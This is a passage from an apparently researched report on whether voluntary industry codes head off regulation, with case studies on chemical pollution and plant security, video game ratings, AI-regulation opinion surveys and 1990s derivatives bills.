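Maxwell and colleagues used records of toxic chemical releases to study what firms do under threat of regulation, which opinion surveys cannot show. A 1986 US law required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989. Between 1987 and 1992, total releases of seventeen of these chemicals fell by 40 percent, although no regulation required the cuts.

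To compare states, Maxwell and colleagues divided each state's annual releases of the seventeen chemicals by the value of goods shipped by seven industries that accounted for most of the pollution. They estimated the threat of regulation from the combined membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per state resident. A state with many members has people who dislike pollution and an organization already in place, so a campaign for a new rule is easier to start.

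Pollution might affect membership, for example if people who value clean air avoid dirty states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore predicted each state's membership from other facts about it, including education, population and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, and used the prediction in place of the actual figure. States with higher predicted membership released significantly less per dollar of shipments. They also cut their releases more over the period, after allowing for how dirty they were at the start.

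This fits the claim that firms restrain themselves when threatened with a law, but membership reflects more than that threat. A state with many Sierra Club members also has customers who prefer clean products, employees who complain and neighbours who go to the newspapers. Using membership predicted from education and voting doesn't remove this problem, because it works only if education and voting affect pollution through environmental groups alone. Educated states may also attract cleaner factories, and Republican states may enforce existing laws less strictly.

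Investors could also have put pressure on firms. Maxwell and colleagues cite Hamilton (1995), who found that the stock market value of reporting firms fell by $4.1 million on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Maxwell and colleagues consider these findings consistent with a greater threat of regulation, but managers worried only about their share price would also have cut emissions.

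Emission rates in different states also became more alike, except in Montana, where the rate did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that publishing the figures made campaigns cheaper almost everywhere, and that only in Montana did a campaign still cost too much to be a threat. One state is weak evidence for this explanation, because a single large plant could keep the rate from falling in a state with little manufacturing. Rates elsewhere may also have become more alike because dirty states can make big improvements more cheaply than clean ones.

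The study's main limitation is that it measures pollution but not legislation. It can show that a stronger threat of regulation goes with larger cuts in pollution, but not that the cuts stopped a law. The seventeen chemicals remained unregulated, which could be because the cuts satisfied the public or because no legislature was ever close to acting.

### Fewer inspections for volunteers

A voluntary federal programme, known as 33/50, covered the same seventeen chemicals. In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined got some good publicity and a little technical help, and those that stayed out or missed the targets faced no penalty. Releases of the seventeen chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent. Maxwell and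 colleagues suggest that firms may have taken the programme as a warning of federal regulation, though they note that critics accused the EPA of overstating the programme's results.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that regulators made fewer inspections of companies that joined a voluntary pollution-reduction programme. This evidence comes from officials' actual decisions about how to use their time, not from a survey. In this programme at least, volunteering seems to have brought a company less attention from regulators, which bears on the worry that cleaning up early will only invite tougher demands.

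Companies that join may be ones that inspectors had less reason to visit anyway, so the reliability of any estimate depends on how well it adjusts for each company's earlier record. Fewer inspections also don't show that a bill was defeated. An agency can move its inspectors elsewhere on its own authority and send them back the next year, while a legislature has to assemble a majority. The study supports the narrower claim that voluntary restraint can soften the enforcement of existing laws, an effect that a researcher who looked only at new legislation would miss.

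### What surveys show about AI

Malhotra and colleagues told people about voluntary environmental programmes and tested whether they still wanted a law. No published experiment seems to have done the same for AI safety commitments. Surveys have asked the simpler question of who people think should make the rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person chose nine times between invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each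 one affected people's choices.

Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. Their preference for rules made by governments over rules made by firms was only about a quarter as large. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents from all countries combined had no clear preference between the two. Respondents favoured governments more strongly in later rounds of choices than in the first, so some may have been forming a view as they chose.

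People therefore seem to care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether a good company code would satisfy the public, because their survey described every proposal as a regulation and did not ask people to choose between a law and a promise that companies could withdraw. Even the less popular kinds of regulation got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

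American polls with more direct questions show larger margins. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. An earlier institute poll, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), found that 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

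Other wording can reverse the result. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 62 percent of voters wanted the technology industry, rather than lawmakers, to lead on regulating AI. Someone who thinks legislators don't understand the technology could give that answer and still want companies to face penalties. In another AI Policy Institute question, the case for mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left all responsibility with users. Given that wording, it is unsurprising that voters chose the standards by 78 percent to 8 percent, as the institute reports.

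People can also support voluntary commitments without thinking they are enough. After the White House pledges of 2023, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reported that most Americans supported companies making such commitments. But many of them did not trust the companies to develop AI responsibly, and many doubted that the federal government could regulate it.

Commitments could still weaken support for a law by making people trust the companies more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 survey of Americans that those with more trust in AI companies were less inclined to support measures such as slowing development or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. The two findings are compatible if trust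 makes people wary of bans but leaves them content with milder rules, much as the environmental experiments would suggest. Both findings are correlations, and people who already dislike regulation may trust companies for that reason. Neither survey tested whether a safety commitment creates trust.

### Five questions for a single case

Because there are so few comparable bills, and no experiment on AI commitments, much of the evidence has to come from individual cases. A single case cannot show how often codes stop laws, but its drafts, votes, letters and speeches can make one explanation of what happened to a law more convincing than another.

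A useful first question is whether a bill had a realistic chance of passing. That means it had a text, a sponsor able to advance it, and enough votes within reach that firms had reason to worry. An agency's draft rule, such as the FCC's on phone bills, can also count, and may be the greater threat because it doesn't need a legislative majority. If no bill or rule was advancing, a code may still have discouraged someone from drafting a bill, though this is very hard to prove.

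A voluntary code is more likely to have stopped a law if the people who decided the law's fate cited the code. A statement by a committee chair or a governor is stronger evidence than one by a trade association. A private letter written before the decision is also stronger evidence than a speech given after it, because politicians who drop a bill to please donors have good reason to praise the industry's new code in public. If a governor explains a veto at length and never mentions the code, the code probably wasn't the main reason.

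A code that stopped a law should also have appeared after the law was threatened and before its prospects worsened. A code that predates the threat was not a response to it, although legislators may still have used it as a reason to do nothing. Even when the timing fits, the code may not have stopped the law. A scandal, for example, can prompt both a bill and a code, and the bill may then fail because people lose interest in the scandal.

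A bill may have failed for reasons other than the code. An election may have changed the majority, a court may have cast doubt on the bill, or a recession may have made any new cost to business unpopular. Lobbying is the hardest cause to separate from a code, since the same firms usually do both at once and their lobbyists use the code as an argument. Comparing the bill with a similar one that the firms lobbied against without offering a code can help. If that bill failed just as quickly, lobbying alone was probably enough to stop the first.

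The last question is what happened where there was no code. Another state or country may have considered a similar law while its firms promised nothing, or a neighbouring industry without a code may have faced the same legislature. If the law passed there and failed where firms had a code, the evidence that the code stopped it is stronger, provided the places were otherwise alike. If it failed in both, the code probably made little difference. Broad codes often leave nothing to compare, and in the experiments they reduced support for a law the most. The phone carriers' alerts reached nearly everyone, so no sizeable part of the American market lacked them, and we can't tell from such a comparison what the FCC would have done without them.

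## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. In August 1985 a leak of toxic chemicals from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital, and Americans could no longer treat Bhopal as a foreign problem.

The accidents also hurt companies that had nothing to do with them. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company could do little to repair its reputation alone, so the large companies turned to their trade association, the Chemical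 Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council). In October 1989 its members ratified Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Nash, who studied such codes across American industries, found that trade associations regulate their members' environmental practices only where the public and the government think an industry is dangerous or can't be trusted.

### What members had to do

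Responsible Care consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, and what customers did with the chemicals. One of the principles committed members to working with governments on "responsible laws", so on paper the programme was not an alternative to legislation.

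The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out but let them set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions in waste and releases but did not specify their size. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was weak. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. It offered slow members help and relied on embarrassment, since their chief executives had to face the others at meetings. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because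 it limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking an agreement.

American nuclear power plant operators had a stronger system of self-regulation than Responsible Care. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants and had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

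### Whether members polluted less

To find out whether Responsible Care reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the same toxic release reports as Maxwell and colleagues. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They used each plant's number of employees and line of business to predict its emissions, then compared the prediction with what the plant reported. Responsible Care members were a small minority of the firms (130 in 1990) but owned about a third of the plants.

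The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. Attracting them was not a failure in itself, since a programme can do the most good among heavy polluters. But members then improved more slowly, relative to their sectors, than companies outside the programme. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during those years. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, but they provide no evidence that it helped its members improve.

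The toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. After King and Lenox allowed for other differences between firms, they found that non-members' annual cuts were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' cuts were only about 2 points larger. They suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' and neighbours' attention to the companies that stayed out. The government's voluntary 33/50 programme was also running during these years, which makes it hard to credit Responsible Care with any general improvement.

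King and Lenox also suggest a more charitable explanation. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

A more basic problem is that companies chose whether to join. If companies that find pollution hard to reduce join to learn from others, a simple comparison of members with non-members will make the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, deal with this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of the work, but nothing has changed at its plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana falls once such companies join, the programme is probably the cause.

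In their working paper, which covers 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee any more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the estimate, membership increased toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. In 2013, with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership increased total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants in that sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would have offset about four years of that decline.

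These estimates depend heavily on the adjustment for who joined. Members look better in the working paper's unadjusted figures, where their air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 percent at other plants. The adjustment assumes that adopting cleaner methods at one plant does not make it much cheaper for a company to clean up its others. That is an awkward assumption for a programme that was supposed to spread good practice, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested it statistically. They also criticise the earlier study for estimating plant sizes partly from a reported ratio of each year's output to the previous year's. A plant whose output fell by a fifth should have reported 0.8, but some might have written 8 or 80.

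The programme covered accidents as well as pollution, and in separate work the same two economists found that membership did improve safety. Accidents had ruined the industry's reputation, so companies may have put more effort into preventing them than into reducing routine emissions.

### The industry's reply

By 2002 the association was already changing the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council responded to the critical research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. He also pointed to a new compulsory security programme with outside verification, and to Responsible Care's recognition at that year's world summit on sustainable development. From 2005, every participant needed independent third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

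The research seems to have contributed to these changes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. He argues that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance and some outside threat, from campaigners or the government, to discipline members. Certification provides these checks. The pollution studies can't measure its effect, because their data end in 1996 and 2001, before certification became compulsory.

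### Laws that passed anyway

Avoiding regulation was probably one of the industry's motives. Sulphuric acid producers founded the association in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. Givel, in a study cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used confidential association documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off new rules. Even Nick Basta, who praised the programme's later development in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, acknowledged that it may have begun as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

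If that was the aim, the programme did not prevent the main environmental laws of the period. The right-to-know law, which created the release reports, passed in 1986, three years before Responsible Care existed, and may have helped to produce it. The association's members ratified the programme four months after the first release figures came out, when anyone could look up what a local plant was putting into the air.

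Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the programme began. The amended act addressed many of the same issues as the industry's codes on pollution and plant safety. It led to technology standards for hazardous air pollutants and required about 15,000 facilities with dangerous chemicals to plan for accidental releases, including an estimate of the worst case.

Reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on the safety of chemicals themselves, took much longer. Congress passed it in 1976 and did not substantially strengthen it until 2016. Responsible Care does not explain the delay well, since the law had already gone thirteen years without a major overhaul when the programme began. The 2016 reform had support from both parties, but the industry has since turned against parts of it. The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical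 reviews* describes a campaign to loosen the law, led by the American Chemistry Council, which says reviews of new chemicals are too slow. Republicans in both chambers released draft bills early in 2026. The Senate draft would no longer require a finding that a new chemical "will not" present an unreasonable risk, only that it is "not likely" to. The companies are seeking this change through legislation and have not offered a new code in exchange.

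Responsible Care might still have made these laws weaker than they would otherwise have been, but Givel's documents are evidence only of what companies hoped to achieve.

### Security at chemical plants after 2001

Chemical plant security is a better test because a specific bill had a realistic chance of passing and the industry wrote a code on the same subject. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials worried that terrorists might attack a plant and release its chemicals over a city. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a worst-case release from any one of 123 facilities could endanger more than a million people. No federal law explicitly required these facilities to protect themselves against terrorists.

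In October 2001, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill that would have required chemical plants to assess their vulnerabilities and send regulators plans for addressing them, which could include storing smaller quantities of chemicals or switching to safer ones. EHS Today's *Bush Administration Sits Out Debate On New Chemical Safety Rules* reports that at an early hearing, the American Chemistry Council's president, Frederick Webber, told senators that companies were already taking many voluntary steps and that the bill was not the right vehicle.

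In June 2002 the council added a security code to Responsible Care. Members had to assess their plants' vulnerabilities, make improvements and have a third party verify that they had made them. The new code was stricter than the original ones, which had no outside verification. This fits the prediction that firms restrain themselves more when a law is a real possibility.

The code did not satisfy the Senate's environment committee, which unanimously approved Corzine's bill on 25 July, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Plant Security Act Approved in Senate Committee* (2002). The committee wrote in its report to the Senate that security gaps remained despite the code. EHS Today's *Senate Committee Approves Chemical Safety Bill* reports that the council did not oppose the bill at that stage.

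The industry's position hardened within weeks. Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Security Heats Up* (2002) describes a letter against the bill signed by the council, the American Petroleum Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. They mentioned their work with federal agencies to prepare for attacks, and objected that the bill would give the Environmental Protection Agency extensive new powers and take responsibility away from the planned Department of Homeland Security. Republican senators who had voted for the bill in committee then turned against it, which Salon (2003) attributes to the industry's money. A companion bill in the House came too late in the session to get out of committee. Corzine's bill died with that Congress, and he reintroduced it in January 2003.

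The code may have helped to defeat the bill, but lobbying explains the defeat better. Senators already knew about the code when they voted for the bill, but the pressure on them changed afterwards. In 2002 the same Congress required larger water systems to assess their vulnerability to terrorists and ordered similar assessments for high-risk ports, so it was evidently willing to impose security rules on some industries. However, those industries differed from chemicals in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the code or the lobbying defeated the bill.

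The executive branch relied more visibly on voluntary action. The Environmental Protection Agency thought the Clean Air Act might already let it regulate plant security, but it feared that companies would challenge this reading in court. It therefore worked with industry groups on voluntary measures while asking for a new law. Government Executive's *New controls on chemical plant security sought* (2003) reported that the industry had so far fought off compulsory rules and that the administration was letting it pursue voluntary ones. Without the code and related efforts, the agency might have had to test its existing powers.

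But the code did not cover most dangerous sites. In March 2003 the GAO found that council members owned or operated only about 1,000 of the 15,000 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act's accident rules (7 percent). These members made most of the country's chemicals by volume, but refineries, water plants, farm suppliers and refrigerated warehouses also hold dangerous chemicals. Other trade groups had their own initiatives, though some only offered guidance. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that voluntary efforts were not enough and that they would support legislation. This is roughly what one would expect from the opinion experiments, given how narrow the code was.

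### The federal programme and its lapse

Congress authorized a federal security programme in 2006, four years after the committee vote, and put it under the Department of Homeland Security, which the business groups had favoured in 2002. The department launched the programme in 2007 as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The GAO found that the department had previously relied mainly on voluntary efforts because existing laws gave it little authority over chemical plants.

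The federal programme set 18 standards, covering matters such as fences, access to sensitive areas, background checks and computer security. Operators of high-risk facilities wrote plans for meeting them, and federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections. By 2023 the department had classed about 3,200 facilities as high-risk. The programme began with a risk assessment, as did the industry's code. Corzine's bill did too, so the resemblance does not show that Congress had turned the code into law.

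The legal authority for the programme expired on 28 July 2023. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The chemical distributors' association complained that the lapse left companies to deal with national security threats "on their own". The American Chemistry Council, which had fought Corzine's bill, also wants the programme back, according to the trade information firm 3E.

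Companies had a practical reason to miss the lapsed federal programme. It had checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive parts of chemical plants against the government's terrorist watchlist, and found 13 who were on it. Companies and trade associations cannot run these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. In GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), federal officials and the industry representatives interviewed both called the loss of these checks the greatest security problem since the lapse.

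The programme has not been revived, and high-risk facilities now decide how much security they need. The government still offers voluntary help, but it has cut most on-site assessments. The number of federal staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. The GAO recommended that the government find a way for companies to have workers checked against the watchlist voluntarily, and seek new legal authority if necessary. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation. The GAO acknowledged that voluntary checks without a regulatory framework could raise complex legal and practical problems, but it kept the recommendation because companies have no other way to use the watchlist.

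## Video game ratings and the federal bill of 1994

In 1993 American parents had no common guide to what a video game contained, and two games had alarmed politicians. In *Mortal Kombat*, a martial arts game, the winner could tear out an opponent's heart. In *Night Trap*, the player tried to protect young women from hooded attackers who drained their blood. Senators Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut and Herb Kohl of Wisconsin wanted a federal panel to create a warning system for parents, and they held a hearing on 9 December.

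On the day of the hearing, a coalition of more than 100 companies announced that the industry would rate its own games. The coalition was trying to head off the legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Executives Aren't Kidding Around With Ratings System* (1993). It offered few details but promised to work them out within a year.

Senator Kohl told the industry, "If you don't do something about it, we will," as Walsh (1993) reported in *Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games*. Senator Lieberman said that ratings were the least the companies could do, and that he would rather they stopped making the worst games. According to the edited transcript in The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021), he also wanted to know who would rate the games and whether every manufacturer would take part. He thought manufacturers should penalize shops in some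 way for selling games to children too young for them.

### A bill that gave the industry a year

Lieberman introduced the Video Game Rating Act of 1994 in the Senate on 3 February, with Kohl and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota as co-sponsors. It would have created a five-member commission, appointed by the president, to spend a year helping the industry develop a voluntary system for describing what was in its games. The commission would close 90 days after finding that the system adequately warned buyers about violence and sex. Without that finding, it could require manufacturers and sellers to provide the information once the year was up.

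The bill was mild. It did not ban the sale of any game to children, and the commission would have had to close by the end of 1996. If Congress had passed the bill in the autumn of 1994, the power to require labels would have lasted little more than a year. The bill also exempted the companies from antitrust law while they agreed on guidelines, much as Maxwell and colleagues recommend for firms that coordinate on pollution cuts. A companion bill in the House had 19 co-sponsors, four of them Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3785*.

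By the hearing of 29 July, twelve large manufacturers, including the rivals Nintendo and Sega, had formed a trade association, which had set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Lieberman said that he and Kohl would drop their proposals once the ratings were in use, according to Supermarket News' *Rating system gets 2 senators votes*. The board began work in September, and neither bill became law.

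The 1994 case is unusually direct evidence that a code stopped a bill. Lieberman, the bill's sponsor, said publicly before the outcome was known that he would drop it if the industry adopted the code. It is less certain that the bill would otherwise have passed. Lieberman's party lost control of both chambers in the November elections, so he would have had to reintroduce it in a Republican Congress. He had also intended the bill mainly to make the industry act. Even if it had passed, the commission it created might well have approved the same ratings and closed.

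### How the ratings work

The board belongs to the industry's trade association, but the board's raters, not the publishers, decide each game's rating. Under the 1994 plan, three people would look at storyboards or videotapes of a game, put it in one of five age categories and add short phrases describing its content. The category that mattered later is M, for "Mature", which covers games suitable for people aged 17 and over.

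A competing association of software publishers planned a rating system for computer games based on a questionnaire that developers would fill in. The senators disliked having two sets of labels. An aide to Lieberman said that the board's parent association represented 60 to 80 percent of the games business and its competitor only 6 percent. Computer game makers later switched to the board's ratings. When the board was ten years old, its president told senators that the whole industry had adopted them (*Congressional Senate testimony from ESRB president Patricia Vance*).

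No law requires publishers to submit their games for rating. But in 1994 Wal-Mart, Toys "R" Us and the games chain Babbage's agreed to stock only rated games, so a publisher that refused would have lost much of its market. Retailers also gave the ratings board a way to punish publishers that hid content from it. In 2005 players found a sex scene that the makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had left hidden in the game's files. The board changed the rating from Mature to Adults Only, and large chains stopped selling the game. The board can also fine publishers, but losing the big chains is probably the greater threat.

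Retailers make a separate promise about how they sell games. Their association encourages them to display information about the ratings, to refuse adults-only games to minors, and to sell M-rated games to minors only with a parent's consent. A cashier who sells an M-rated game to a child without that consent breaks the store's policy but not the law. According to the board's own *FTC: ESRB Has Most Effective Ratings Enforcement*, many large chains belong to a council run by the board, which sends test shoppers to check their stores twice a year.

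### Sending children to the till

In June 1999 President Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games. The figures below come from the FTC, except those for 2007 and 2008, which come from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*.

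| Survey | Children able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2007 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Six years after the board began work, a 14-year-old could buy almost any game. In 2000, only 15 percent of cashiers asked the child's age, and only 12 percent of shops provided information about the ratings. The senators had dropped their bill in return for labels, and they got little beyond that. Shops began to turn children away in large numbers only after a government agency started publishing how often they sold to them.

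The table somewhat overstates the later improvement. About a quarter of the 406 shops in the 2005 survey were local or regional sellers, which sold to 63 percent of the children, while national sellers sold to 35 percent. The last two surveys covered only chains, so a fairer estimate of the change after 2005 is a fall from about 35 percent to 13 percent. Small shops may have improved much less.

Shops still became stricter about games than about other entertainment. According to the FTC, children succeeded in 24 percent of their attempts to buy tickets for R-rated films in 2012, 30 percent for R-rated DVDs and 47 percent for music CDs with a warning label. Target turned away all 37 children who tried to buy an M-rated game, but it sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of those who tried. The cashiers were evidently able to check a child's age, so the difference must come from something particular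 to games.

The board's test shoppers may be one reason for the fall, and the threat of a law may be another. The largest fall came between the 2003 and 2005 surveys. Illinois and California both passed laws against selling certain games to minors in 2005, and late that year Senator Hillary Clinton introduced a federal bill to fine shops that sold M-rated games to them. Her bill, which would have written the retailers' promise into law, failed. The timing fits the economists' prediction that firms restrain themselves more under a stronger threat, but the surveys can't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of the board's checks.

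The surveys also don't measure what children play. A child who can't buy a game may borrow it from a friend or ask a parent, and according to evidence in a later court case, parents were involved in 83 percent of game purchases for minors. Ratings did little to make games less violent, which was Lieberman's larger aim, and may have had the opposite effect. Nintendo had insisted on removing the blood from the first *Mortal Kombat*, but it accepted the sequel uncut once the ratings board existed.

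### Why outsiders could check the code

Anyone standing at the till can see a game being sold to a child, so a tester doesn't need technical training or access to company records. Responsible Care had no equivalent check, since its members reported on their own progress towards targets they had chosen themselves. The FTC had no stake in the result, and it published the figures for each large chain by name. For the 2010 survey, for example, it reported that Walmart had sold to 20 percent of the children and GameStop to 9 percent.

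The check was more meaningful because nearly all publishers took part. Opinion experiments suggest that a code's persuasiveness depends on broad participation. Here, it also meant that a tester could find the same rating letter on a game in any large shop and expect the same refusal. If a third of publishers had stayed out, shops could have sold unrated violent games to children without breaking a promise.

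The bill helped even before anyone could test the ratings at store checkouts. Under the bill, an adequate system had to warn buyers about violence and sex, and Lieberman had already listed his questions in public. When the companies returned with their plan in July 1994, the senators could compare it with a written standard and still pursue the bill if the plan fell short.

Whether a game deserves its rating is much harder to check. The FTC's shoppers accepted the M on the box as given, and the board's raters relied on material that publishers had chosen to send. A 2006 Senate bill, which also failed, would have required the board to have access to a game's full content before rating it. The surveys also covered only boxed games in shops, whereas many people now download their games without a cashier who could refuse the sale.

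### The constitutional explanation

The First Amendment protects speech so strongly that perhaps no law on violent games could have survived in court, with or without an industry code. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's 2005 law, which banned the sale of violent games to minors and required an "18" on the box. The majority held that games have the same protection as books and films, and that the United States has no tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children. Lower courts had been reaching similar results for years. By November 2006 the industry had won ten major cases and governments none, according to *First Amendment video games score gamers 10 censors 0* (2006), a Technology Liberation Front blog post critical of regulation.

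In 1994, however, the courts had not settled the question. As late as 2000, a federal trial court allowed Indianapolis to restrict children's access to violent games because it saw no difference in principle, for children, between graphic violence and sexual material. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2001, as *Shielding Children* (2008) recounts.

The senators had also drafted their bill with free speech in mind, which is partly why it dealt with information instead of sales. The Illinois law of 2005 is the best guide to how such a law would have fared in court. It required an "18" sticker on sexually explicit games, and signs and brochures in shops to explain the industry's ratings. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Rod R. Blagojevich*, Judge Williams (2006) ruled against all these requirements and the law's ban on sales. A state can make a seller disclose a plain fact,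 such as the mercury in a product, but the sticker would have forced shops to pass on the state's opinion of a game. By this reasoning, a compulsory federal age rating would probably have failed, while a rule that publishers describe a game's content neutrally would have had a better chance. The 1994 bill required only "adequate information" and would have left the choice between the two to the commission.

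The First Amendment therefore explains why judges blocked the later sales bans much better than it explains what happened to the 1994 bill. Those bans also show the limits of the code's political effect, since state legislatures passed them even though nearly every game already had a rating.

The code did give the industry a better argument in court. A government that restricts speech because of its content must show that a less restrictive measure would not work as well, and a working voluntary system is an obvious candidate for such a measure. Williams wrote that Illinois could have made parents more aware of the board's ratings. In *Brown*, the majority cited the ratings and the FTC's praise for them, and concluded that the "remaining modest gap" in parents' control did not justify a law. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that about 20 percent of children under 17 could still buy M-rated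 games. The majority answered that about 18 percent of retailers sold alcohol to minors, which has long been illegal.

California would probably have lost even without the ratings, since the majority thought the law's failure to cover other violent entertainment was enough to defeat it. But only five of the nine justices joined that opinion. Two others, Alito and Roberts, rejected the law because its definition of a violent game was too vague, and they did not rule out a better-drafted law.

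After June 2011, shops had much less reason to fear a law. If that fear had been the only reason cashiers checked ages, sales to children should have started to rise. But when the FTC sent its shoppers out again between April and June 2012, the share who could buy an M-rated game was still 13 percent. A year is a short time for a habit to fade, though, and chains that had already trained their cashiers would have saved little by telling them to stop.

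## Self-policing in over-the-counter derivatives before 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the price of wheat. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at an interest rate that moves with the market. It can enter an interest rate swap, agreeing to pay a bank a fixed 6 percent a year on $100 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate rises to 8 percent, the bank owes the company a net $2 million a year, which covers the extra interest on the loan. Some derivatives trade on exchanges on standard terms, but most swaps are over-the-counter derivatives, which means the parties negotiate the terms privately.

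The parties never exchange the $100 million, which is the notional amount they use to calculate payments. It is much larger than what they can lose. According to GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996), over-the-counter contracts worldwide had a notional value of $47.5 trillion in March 1995, but replacing them all would have cost $2.2 trillion.

That smaller figure was still a lot of money that firms owed one another, often without collateral (cash or securities handed over to cover what a party owes). The Securities Industry Association (1994) acknowledged in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that dealers had to take "significant amounts of unsecured credit risk" to compete. It was also hard to see how these debts connected, because a company knows what its bank owes it under a swap but not what the bank owes everyone else. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) warned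 that 15 closely linked dealers handled much of the American derivatives business, and that the sudden failure of one could endanger the others and lead to a taxpayer-funded rescue.

### The bills of 1994 and the dealers' offer

In 1993 the Group of Thirty, a policy organization of central bankers, private bankers and academics, published recommended practices for managing derivatives. Bank examiners could press banks to follow such guidance, but for most other firms it was voluntary. Securities firms kept much of their derivatives business in affiliated companies, which the SEC had no authority to examine.

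In May 1994 the GAO recommended that Congress require federal regulation of all major dealers, starting with the affiliates of securities firms and insurance companies. Members of Congress introduced six bills on derivatives that year. One of them, H.R. 4503, would have required regulators to set consistent standards for capital, accounting, disclosure and examinations, according to the GAO.

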